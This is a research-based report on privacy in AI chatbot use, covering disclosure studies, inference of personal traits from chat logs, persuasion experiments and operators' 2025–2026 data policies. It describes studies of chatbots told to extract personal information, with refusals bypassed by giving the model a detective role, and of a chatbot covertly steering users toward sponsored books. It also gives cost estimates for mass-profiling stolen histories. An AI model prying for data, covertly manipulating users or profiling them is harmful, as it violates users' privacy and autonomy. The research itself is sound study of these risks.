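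Later data suggest that personal use is growing. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes an OpenAI analysis of 100,000 conversations, published in February 2026, in which work-related messages declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 but covers only accounts that individuals generally manage for themselves, so some of the decline may come from workers moving to accounts that their employers provide. Personal use also includes innocuous tasks, such as planning a barbecue.

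### Counting personal details in real chats

Researchers outside the companies lack access to users' chat histories, so some have asked users to share them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their records from OpenAI and hand them over. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Both teams used a language model to label the personal information.

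Two other studies had a narrower focus. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) searched ChatGPT conversations for health information. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) used WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot.

| Study | Material | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Nearly 1 million messages | Messages about relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% |
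| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 conversations | Sensitive topics, such as sexual preferences or drug use | Almost 15% |
| *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* | About 180,000 conversations | Conversations with explicit personal health information | 21.3% |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million messages | Messages with any personal information | 34.5% |
| Karnam and colleagues | About 135,000 conversations | Conversations with any personal data | 35% |

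Estimates vary partly because some studies count whole conversations and others count single exchanges. A conversation counts as containing personal data if it includes even one disclosure, and the conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected had six exchanges on average. When they counted single exchanges, the share with personal data fell from 35 to 22 per cent.

The definition of "personal" matters even more. A quarter of the personal messages that Zaman and Garimella found were about work or education, which many people would discuss with a stranger. Messages about mood and personality, mental health, or family and relationships made up 17 per cent of the personal messages, or about 6 per cent of all messages. That is three times OpenAI's figure for relationships and reflection. The collection also contained about 8,000 messages with account credentials.

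The health figure also includes a lot of mild material, such as the age, sex or job that users gave so that fitness advice would suit them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* puts 3.6 per cent of conversations in its two highest risk grades, which include stigmatised conditions and the names of hospitals. The researchers found direct clinical identifiers, such as medical record numbers, in 632 conversations.

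Mireshghallah and colleagues also ran a commercial detector for names, addresses and other identifiers, which flagged more than 70 per cent of queries. Some of what it flagged was not personal information, because it counted the names of characters in stories and sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. It also missed some things that people would most want to keep private, such as a question about how much cannabis to put in milk, which contains no identifier.

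These counts don't measure how serious a disclosure is, because a job title and a suicidal thought each count as one item. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a paper based partly on donated chats with companion bots, lists trauma, self-hatred and thoughts of suicide among the subjects of the most intimate chats.

Donated histories have their own biases. Someone with a damaging secret in their ChatGPT history is unlikely to sell it to a university for a few dollars, so the donations probably understate how much sensitive information people share. But Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and such heavy users may confide more than most. The labels, which GPT-4o produced, are also imperfect. Those for personal data matched human judgements 79 per cent of the time.

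Their main advantage is that they follow the same people for years. In 2023, between 60 and 70 per cent of participants disclosed something personal in a given month. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share rose steadily to more than 90 per cent, and participants disclosed more kinds of information. One possible explanation is growing trust. Another is that people were using ChatGPT for more purposes, which gave them more occasions to mention themselves.

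In the histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, people started disclosing personal information early and continued at a nearly constant rate. The typical user disclosed something personal within the first 14 per cent of messages, and the first half of a history held, on average, 52 per cent of the disclosures.

### A chatbot built to pry

The logs mostly show what people tell an assistant that isn't set up to draw out personal information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of instructing chatbots to do so. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, each combining one of three openly available models with one of four sets of standing instructions.

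One set produced an ordinary chatbot. Another had the chatbot ask for personal information outright, and a third had it answer the user's question first and then ask. The fourth, which the researchers called reciprocal, added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. The researchers got around the models' usual refusal to pry by giving them a role such as detective.

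The ordinary chatbot collected almost no personal details, the two blunt ones collected the most, and the reciprocal one came in between. People noticed that the blunt chatbots asked for too much, rated them as riskier and lied to them more often. The researchers checked a sample of participants' answers against recruitment records and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to a blunt chatbot and only four to the reciprocal one. People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and it aroused little suspicion.

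Zhan and colleagues also offered some people a more personalised chat if they filled in their details on a web form. Only 24 per cent disclosed anything, compared with more than 90 per cent of those who talked to the prying chatbots.

The participants were paid volunteers who spent about 20 minutes on the whole study, and they most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. These details are far less sensitive than an affair or a crime. But a real assistant has months to collect information, and the attack needs very little skill, since the four versions of each model differed only in their instructions. Anyone can publish a chatbot with its own instructions on platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store, which already had more than three million of them, and an operator writes the instructions for its own assistant.

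The experiment can't show whether people would have told a human interviewer more or less, because everyone in it faced a chatbot or a form. *Disclose with Care* (2026) has the same limitation. In that study, a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic, and some could edit the transcript afterwards, either alone or with help from an AI. The AI-aided editing reduced identifying information without making the answers less useful to the researchers. This suggests that people reveal unnecessary details in conversation and will remove them if someone points them out. To compare machines with people directly, an experimenter would have to ask everyone the same questions and vary only whether the listener seemed to be a person or a machine.

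### Why people confide in software

If people hold back mainly because they fear being judged, they should find it easier to talk to a chatbot, which won't look shocked or treat them coldly afterwards, and some do. The charity OnSide commissioned a survey of about 5,000 British 11- to 18-year-olds. Among those who turned to AI for support or company, nearly 20 per cent did so because it was easier than talking to a person, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. One in ten had nobody else to talk to. Only 6 per cent of those who talked to chatbots trusted them more than a real person.

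People therefore don't always confide most easily in those they trust most. A woman who has started drinking again may tell the assistant before she tells her husband, although she trusts her husband more, because the assistant's opinion of her doesn't matter. This is reasonable unless she takes the lack of a reaction to mean that nobody will ever read what she said.

Human-like behaviour may also encourage people to talk. This fits poorly with the first explanation, because a more human listener should seem more capable of judging. Karnam and colleagues found that users disclosed personal data in 26 per cent of exchanges in which ChatGPT behaved like a person, for example by expressing sympathy, and in 20 per cent of the others. The disclosures could easily have caused the behaviour instead, because chatbots tend to express sympathy after someone has disclosed something. Voice may matter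 too. People treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35 per cent of spoken exchanges and 14 per cent of the rest, though those who wanted company may have chosen to speak.

The share of ChatGPT's replies with human-like features rose from about 30 per cent in mid-2024 to around 60 per cent by the end of the study. The operator had made the assistant more personable, and this was not a response to users, whose own behaviour towards it hardly changed.

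Reciprocity is the habit of sharing something personal with someone who has done the same. Zhan and colleagues built a chatbot that used this habit by telling users other people's personal stories, since it had none of its own. One participant who talked to it reported feeling "comfortable enough to share more information about my concerns". The experiment is better evidence of cause than the logs are, because the researchers assigned participants to chatbots at random. But the reciprocal chatbot's instructions combined stories, sympathy and promises of confidentiality, so the results can't show which of these affected how much people shared.

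People often disclose things simply because the assistant gives better answers when it has more information. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students tended to include sensitive information if they thought the chatbot needed it, and to remove it if that was easy. One didn't want to use false names because they would appear in the output and need correcting by hand. The donated histories fit this explanation. Few people would think of writing a covering letter as confiding in the assistant, yet more than half of the conversations about job applications and drafting emails contained personal data, about the same share as for health.

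If people disclose information mainly for convenience, making chatbots colder or less chatty would do little to reduce what they share. Connectors could increase disclosure further, because a user who links an inbox no longer has to decide which names and details to type in.

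## What the records reveal, and whether they help someone manipulate users

Counting what people tell an assistant understates what an intruder or operator could learn from the records, because a model can also work out facts that nobody stated. Suppose a user types this message:

> Can I get from Hillhead to Govan on the subway by seven? I was 3.6 after lunch and had to stop for jelly babies, so I'm late for our 20-year school reunion.

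The message hints at a city, an age and an illness without naming them. Hillhead and Govan are stations on the Glasgow subway. Most people leave school in their late teens, so someone at a 20-year reunion is probably in their late thirties. A reading of 3.6 followed by sweets looks like low blood sugar in the units British patients use, and suggests diabetes treated with insulin.

Any of these guesses could be wrong. A reunion attracts people who have moved away, so the user may live in London and be visiting Glasgow for the evening. A later question about Glasgow's bin collections would make it much more likely that the user lives there, and a long chat history has plenty of such questions.

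### What models have deduced from real text

The best-known early test of attribute inference used posts on Reddit, an online forum. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 520 public profiles and asked nine language models to deduce eight attributes, including location, age, income and relationship status. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5 per cent of the time and the correct answer among its top three guesses 95.2 per cent of the time. One example is a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

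Deleting the obvious clues helped only partly. After a commercial tool removed place names, dates, ages and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent.

These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, because the researchers labelled the profiles themselves rather than asking the people who wrote them. They also chose forums where personal details were likely to appear, and left out labels they were unsure of. Some attributes are much easier to infer than others. GPT-4 scored 97.8 per cent on sex, which a random guess would get right about half the time, and 62.5 per cent on income.

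Zaman and Garimella had better answers to check against, because the people who donated their ChatGPT histories also filled in a survey. The researchers deleted every message that a filter had flagged for stating the user's age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role. They then gave what was left of 1,057 histories to Llama 3.3, an openly available model. The table gives its scores, which are on a scale from 0 to 1 and reflect both wrong guesses and missed cases.

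| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age band | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model could infer country fairly easily, partly because Brazilians write in Portuguese. It barely beat a much simpler program at inferring age. When it got country or gender right, it typically needed only the first 5 per cent of the history.

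Llama's mistakes followed stereotypes. It correctly identified only half of the women, about half of the Pakistanis and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it treated technical questions as a sign of being male, fluent English as a sign of being American, and current interests as a sign of being young. A female engineer in Lahore therefore keeps some privacy by accident, but anyone who relies on her profile will treat her as someone she is not. An operator would make fewer of these mistakes because it also has the messages the researchers deleted.

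For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers could compare ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube records. The chats were better for guessing age, education and voting preference, while the searches were better for religion, income and gender. So a chat history isn't clearly more revealing than a search history on these attributes, but an intruder with both would learn more than from either alone.

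Personality is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained small models on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three levels of each trait. Accuracy reached 61 per cent at best and improved with longer histories, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. Random guessing among three equally common levels would be right a third of the time. Conversations about relationships and personal reflection gave the models a 44 per cent relative improvement over the baseline for extraversion, but for some traits the models did little better than chance. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between personality scores that models inferred from text and people's own questionnaire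 answers. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation between people.

Often, though, the assistant has already written the profile, so nobody needs to infer it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. Only 4 per cent followed a detectable request to remember something, and ChatGPT had saved the rest unprompted. About half held psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure, especially over big career decisions. Of the users, 35 per cent had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. The researchers could trace 84 per cent of entries directly to what the user had said. GPT-4o classified the entries for personal data and agreed with human checkers 74 per cent of the time, so the shares are approximate.

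Removing the account name from a stolen history may not protect its owner either. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and had it identify people from pseudonymous profiles and interview transcripts. The agent identified many of them with few mistakes, matching what a human investigator would need hours per person to do.

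### The cost of reading a million histories

A spy who stole a million files used to need staff to read them. The staff had to be paid, and any of them might talk. Many secrets in large archives were safe because nobody had time to find them.

Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling 5,814 comments for the Reddit study, or 70 seconds per comment, which gives a rough idea of the labour involved. The people who gave their histories to Zaman and Garimella had written more than a thousand messages each. At 70 seconds per message, labelling a thousand messages from each of a million users would take nearly 11,000 people a year of full-time work. If they earned $50,000 each, their wages would exceed $500 million. A spy's staff would skim, but even at ten times the speed, the job would need more than a thousand people, all of whom would have to keep it secret.

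A language model reads text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. If each user has written 1,000 messages of 100 tokens, the model reads 100,000 tokens per user, or 100 billion for a million users. If it then writes 1,000 tokens about each person, that is enough for a profile like the one in *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), which used a short prompt to have a model turn a ChatGPT history into a psychological description of at most 20 lines.

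At an assumed list price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the whole job costs $105,000, or about ten cents a person. Prices vary greatly between models, so the table also shows prices ten times lower and ten times higher. The message lengths are also assumptions.

| What the model reads about each user | Tokens read per user | Cost for a million users at $0.10 and $0.50 | At $1 and $5 | At $10 and $50 |
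|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entries only | 1,000 | $600 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| A sample of 400 messages | 40,000 | $4,500 | $45,000 | $450,000 |
| All 1,000 messages | 100,000 | $10,500 | $105,000 | $1,050,000 |
| All messages and the assistant's replies | 500,000 | $50,500 | $505,000 | $5,050,000 |

Heavy users' records would cost more to process, though a thief could limit the cost by sampling them, as one study did. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), which showed people what a model had inferred about them, reports that some users have thousands of conversations. To finish within a single session, its researchers processed at most 100 recent conversations per person and up to four messages from each, which is where the sample of 400 messages comes from.

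The operator already has the text and the models, so it could do this for less than the list price. A thief could run an openly available model on rented machines and avoid sending stolen files to an AI company that might notice. The companies' safeguards did little in 2023, when Staab and colleagues found that Google's models refused 10.7 per cent of their requests to profile people and the other companies' models refused at most 2.8 per cent.

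A cheap first reading still produces many false accusations. Suppose a blackmailer is looking for affairs, and 1 per cent of a million users have written about one. If the model finds 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 9,000 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly. A second, more careful reading of the flagged files with the expensive model would cost only about $61,000, which the blackmailer can afford. Someone who only wants to deny people insurance or a job may not bother with it, and the people wrongly flagged would never know why they were turned down.

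### Whether personal data make arguments more persuasive

A blackmailer can simply threaten to reveal a secret, but a political campaign that wants to change someone's mind has to turn what it knows about them into a better argument. The evidence that models can do this is much weaker than it first appeared.

The most widely cited experiment appears in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers measured how far people had moved towards their opponent's side by the end.

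When GPT-4 had the six personal facts, the odds of greater agreement with it were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them. This figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Humans did slightly worse when they had the data, though this too could have been chance.

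The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that difference as statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* published in September 2026 (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error. The new estimate is that the facts raised the odds of agreement by 48.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 127.6 per cent. If 30 per cent of people would have agreed without personalisation, the central estimate would raise this to about 39 per cent, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4.

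A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the larger figure, 81.2 per cent, as the gain from personalisation over a persuader without the data, and did not mention that this persuader was human. Its own experiment can't show how much personalisation adds, because all its persuasive texts were personalised.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a far larger sample. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Some models received the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. The researchers also trained models on conversations personalised with nine further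 facts about the person, such as age and party.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the models to supply plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Training also had a larger effect than personalisation. In one method, an openly available model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a separate model predicted would be most persuasive, which added 2.32 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

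The two results conflict less than they appear to. A benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found fits within the very wide range that Salvi and colleagues now report. The effect may also really differ between the two settings. In the debates, GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for evidence, so choosing the right argument for the listener may have mattered more. The British participants discussed their own opinions at greater length. The debate instructions also told GPT-4 to use the personal facts astutely, and a model that is only given such facts may do little with them.

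The kind of personal information may also matter. In an earlier study, Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages to people's demographics didn't make the messages more persuasive. Critics replied that age or gender may be irrelevant to how someone thinks about an issue, and that tailoring to personality or moral values might work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result might be a lower bound on the effect of tailoring, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

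Later experiments only partly support the critics. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, ran three studies with 618 people. Matching a message to the reader's personality had weak and inconsistent effects at first. It worked reliably only when the researchers made the models stick to the main features of the recommended product or action and vary the style.

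Clumsy tailoring can even backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood defences in a fictional city. An assistant then argued against the experts' recommendation. It told some participants that it would use their job, studies or hobbies to explain things, and with some it added praise and emojis. The plain assistant changed people's confidence in the experts most. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, and tailoring had no detectable effect on that decision.

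An assistant that says it will discuss flood barriers in terms of someone's love of tennis is a poor manipulator, and a skilled one would hide this. Still, the experiment shows why a comparison group is essential. Yazan and colleagues also describe three political experiments in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in a later analysis. When the researchers ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalisation, they found no significant difference.

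### Steering people without their secrets

The operator may not need a user's file to influence the user's choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using the search page, which ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent picked one, compared with 26.8 per cent of those using a chatbot that merely displayed them first. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2 per cent.

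Clear labels and a warning reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book only to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could have been due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose, 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than 15 per cent noticed any bias.

The experiment shows that a few lines of instructions can have a large effect without personal data. Such data might still help with selling, since the experiment didn't vary how much the chatbot knew about people. Choosing a free e-book is also a low-stakes decision, and people might be more careful when choosing a mortgage.

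Given this result, deleting a user's history would protect them well against blackmail, but much less against an assistant whose instructions favour someone else.

### What nobody has tested

The models in these experiments had a few demographic facts, a stated opinion, a personality score or a hobby, rather than years of a person's confidences. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, found larger shifts in opinion when a model had a user's characteristics than when it had only the user's previous answer. The paper offers, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a broader profile will change opinions more.

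*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the experiment that comes closest to reproducing a real assistant's memory. It randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots and had them ask that chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. One chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and the third had only the current chat.

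Memory didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot, or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. They may have accepted slightly more of its plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance. People also reported being less willing to follow the advice of both personalised chatbots after the first day. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its different instructions may have been the cause.

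Memory may also lead people to reveal more, which gives the chatbot more to remember. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them, although their own ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ. Even on the last day, the chatbot had summaries of at most 80 minutes of conversation, and it was trying to help. The study therefore provides little evidence about a chatbot that has talked with someone for three years and is trying to get something from them.

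More data might help less than expected, since models still guess personality and voting preference rather poorly from long histories. But long records could allow kinds of manipulation that weren't tested in these experiments. If the woman who has started drinking again usually writes to her assistant late at night after an argument, the operator would know when she was most likely to agree to something. No experiment here varied the timing of an appeal, and testing that ethically on people who didn't know about it would be hard.

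Averages can also hide a small number of people who are very easy to manipulate. Suppose personal data make no difference to most people but shift the opinions of one person in a thousand by 50 points. This would raise the average effect by only 0.05 points, too small for Hackenburg and colleagues to have detected even with nearly 77,000 participants. An assistant with a billion users would have a million such users.

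## What operators keep, and what their policies let them do

An operator already has its users' records, and its users have accepted a policy on how it may use them, so it doesn't need to steal them. Few people read these policies. An operator can also change its policy for every user on the same day.

### Six companies' policies in 2025

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University compared the policies for chatbots from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They then opened new accounts and collected the documents linked from the sign-up screens and settings. This gave them 28 documents, six from OpenAI.

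The researchers coded the documents by hand, marking each passage about a practice such as retention or sharing, so they could compare the companies on each practice. Most of their categories came from California's consumer privacy law, which binds all six companies. They took some from European law and added others for practices specific to AI. A second researcher checked each person's coding.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The finding is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy didn't mention AI training. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its chatbot saying the company might use interactions to improve its AI models, and their summary table lists Amazon's default as unspecified. Business customers' chats were generally excluded from training by default, so routine work data started with more protection than consumers'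 private disclosures.

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI could keep chats indefinitely. The other three eventually deleted most chats but seemed to keep some indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

The researchers also concluded that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, though they inferred this partly from what the policies left out. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, but Meta and OpenAI accepted users from age 13 and described no separate treatment for teenagers. Microsoft excluded under-18s from training. Anthropic didn't accept them as users, though it didn't check ages before opening an account.

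Some companies combine chats with what they learn elsewhere. Microsoft's policy allowed training on data from its Bing search engine and on people's interactions with advertisements, and Meta's covered posts, photos and captions but not private messages. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), King gives a hypothetical example of where this could lead. Someone asks for heart-friendly recipes, and the company's software classes that person as medically vulnerable. The person then sees advertisements for medicines, and the information might eventually reach an insurer. The study didn't trace any real user's data along such a path.

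A policy study can show only what a company permits itself to do. Lawyers tend to write policies broadly to cover future products, so a company may never use some of its permissions. It may also break its own rules, and a reader couldn't tell from the documents. King and colleagues assume that a company that "may" train on chats does so unless it explicitly rules this out. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type, but someone would have to inspect the company's training data to establish that a particular chat went into a model.

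### Four companies' policies in 2026

The table updates the comparison for four of the companies. The OpenAI entries come from its *US privacy policy* (2026), and the Google entries from the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying help page. The Anthropic entries combine policy text recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, with Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The Meta entries come partly from Open Terms Archive's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, which compares old and new terms, and partly from *Provision record* (2026), in which ConductAtlas found no stated retention period for AI interactions.

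| | OpenAI (10 September 2026) | Anthropic (8 July 2026) | Google (29 June and 15 July 2026) | Meta (December 2025 to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Allowed unless the user opts out | Allowed unless the user opts out | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Allowed, with no clear opt-out in 2025 |
| Usual storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days after deletion, and up to 5 years for de-identified training data | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No stated period |
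| Longer storage | For safety, security or legal reasons | Up to 2 years for flagged chats and 5 years for feedback | Up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed | No stated period |
| Advertising | Personalised ads on the Free and Go plans | No ads in Claude | Chats not used for ads | Chats used to personalise ads, except on some sensitive topics |

Anthropic's entries may already be slightly out of date. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) notes a further revision on 12 September, which added 11 sentences.

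Suppose the woman who has started drinking again tells the assistant, then deletes the conversation. OpenAI would remove it within 30 days, unless it had a safety or legal reason to keep it or had already separated a copy from her account for training. Anthropic would delete it within 30 days and leave it out of future training, but not out of a training run already in progress. Google would delete the chat from her history, but if a reviewer had already read it, the company could keep a copy without her account details for up to three years.

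Operators store more than conversations. Under its July policy, Anthropic may collect an identity document and a facial template when it asks someone to verify their age or identity. If a user connects their phone contacts to ChatGPT, OpenAI uploads details of people who may never have used its services.

The companies themselves advise users to limit what they share. In its notice, Google calls Gemini "your personal AI assistant" and asks people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic recommends care with health records and financial details. OpenAI also tells people to take special care over what they provide. This advice is honest, but it makes the assistants less useful as confidants.

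### Why operators want the data

Operators need to store some data to give the assistant memory and keep the service running. Even a temporary Gemini chat stays on Google's servers for 72 hours. Google uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for replies and keeps the full 72 hours partly in case its systems fail.

Operators also need some records to catch abuse. If a company deleted every chat immediately, it would struggle to notice that one customer was using the assistant to defraud hundreds of people. When Anthropic asked to train on consumers' chats, it argued in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the data would help it detect scams and abuse more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations. If so, staff might read fewer innocent people's chats when users share more data.

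These reasons don't all justify the same amount of storage. Remembering a nut allergy takes one line of text, and investigating abuse takes the suspicious chats. Neither requires an operator to train a general model on everyone's conversations. Operators say such training improves the product. Microsoft, for example, says more varied conversations help Copilot serve different regions and languages. King and colleagues object that such appeals leave out the risks to the user. They single out OpenAI's label for its training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think is meant to make people feel guilty about refusing. With a billion users, one person's refusal makes almost no difference to the model.

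OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users opt out of training, delete chats and hold temporary ones. These controls are useful but have exceptions. Anthropic may still train on chats that its safety systems flag or that users report, even if those users have opted out. When Keep Activity is off, Google's reviewers may still read chats for safety purposes, and Google can still make anonymised data from chats to improve its services.

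Defaults probably matter more than these controls. Suppose a service has a billion users and only one in ten opens the training setting. At most 100 million people will contribute their chats if training is off by default, but at least 900 million will if it is on.

### Advertising

In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and advertisements to show them (Meta, 2025). More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI at the time. The change took effect on 16 December, and Open Terms Archive found the new purpose in both Instagram's and Facebook's terms.

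Users can't opt out of having their AI chats influence the ads they see except by not using Meta's AI, according to *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025). They can limit ads on particular topics, but Meta still uses their conversations. If someone has linked their Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp accounts, a chat in one app can influence the ads in another. Meta left the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea out of the launch while it dealt with regulators there, according to *Meta AI chats personalized advertising*.

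Meta promised not to target advertisements using sensitive topics such as health, sexual orientation, political views, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. This would rule out King's example of the recipes and the medicines if Meta's software classed the recipes as a health matter, but it might not. A request for alcohol-free cocktails could come from a recovering alcoholic or from someone planning a baby shower, and the software might well class it as food and drink. Meta didn't name debt, divorce or infidelity among the sensitive topics. The promise also covers only targeting, so Meta may still store what people tell it about their health.

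According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had an internal target of $2.4 billion in ad revenue for the year. That is about $2 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom were using ChatGPT before it had ads. Only people on the Free and Go plans see the ads. Advertisers also tell OpenAI what people buy, which helps it measure whether the ads worked.

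In its advertising principles, OpenAI promises to keep conversations "private from advertisers" and never to sell users' data to them. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI's Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds* quotes these principles and doubts that OpenAI can serve advertisements without using the contents of conversations. But OpenAI could use them and still keep its promises, because it can choose an advertisement based on a conversation without showing the conversation to the advertiser.

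An advertiser can still learn something when a user clicks, even without seeing the chat. If a law firm pays to reach people who are thinking about divorce, anyone who arrives through that advertisement is probably thinking about divorce.

Separately, OpenAI promotes its own products on other companies' sites. To do this, it shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners, according to The Keyword, and turns marketing cookies on by default for free users, who can opt out. In its policy, OpenAI says it doesn't "sell" personal data but acknowledges that some state laws classify this sharing as targeted advertising.

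Google doesn't use Gemini chats for advertising. It promises to tell users clearly if this changes, but that promise leaves it free to make the change. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes Claude as ad-free and lists this as a company commitment.

ChatGPT already has advertising, and Meta has changed its terms to bring AI chats into its advertising business. The possibility that chats will end up in an insurer's files is still only a fear.

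### Staff and contractors

People hired to improve Meta's AI have read users' intimate conversations. King and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider investigation in which contractors said they routinely saw information identifying the users whose chats they reviewed. The reporters identified at least one person from material the contractors shared. The investigation provides evidence of what happens in practice, which Meta's policy could not, although Instagram's *Privacy Policy* does mention that the company sometimes reviews information manually.

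The investigation doesn't show that a contractor used anything against a user. Somebody has to check whether an assistant gave dangerous advice, and reading a chat for that purpose under published terms is not in itself a betrayal. But each additional reader is another person who might reveal what users wrote or take a bribe.

To reduce this risk, Google separates chats from accounts before sending the chats to outside contractors, and Anthropic does so before anyone reviews a chat for training. Anthropic also limits access to a small number of staff and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive details. These measures should stop casual snooping, but what a user says in a conversation can still identify them.

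Users can also send a conversation for review without quite realising it. Suppose the woman has turned off training, the assistant answers her message about drinking with a sangria recipe, and she presses the thumbs-down button. Anthropic may then store the entire conversation for five years and use it to improve its models. If she did this in Gemini with Keep Activity off, Google would collect up to the last 24 hours of her chats, including any files and material from connected apps. A trained reviewer might read them, and Google could keep what the reviewer read for up to three years. The companies disclose all this, but an annoyed user is unlikely to look it up before pressing the button.

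### Advice that favours a partner

An operator could also take payment from a company and have the assistant recommend it. The e-book experiment described earlier shows that such steering can work, but not that any operator does it, because researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions.

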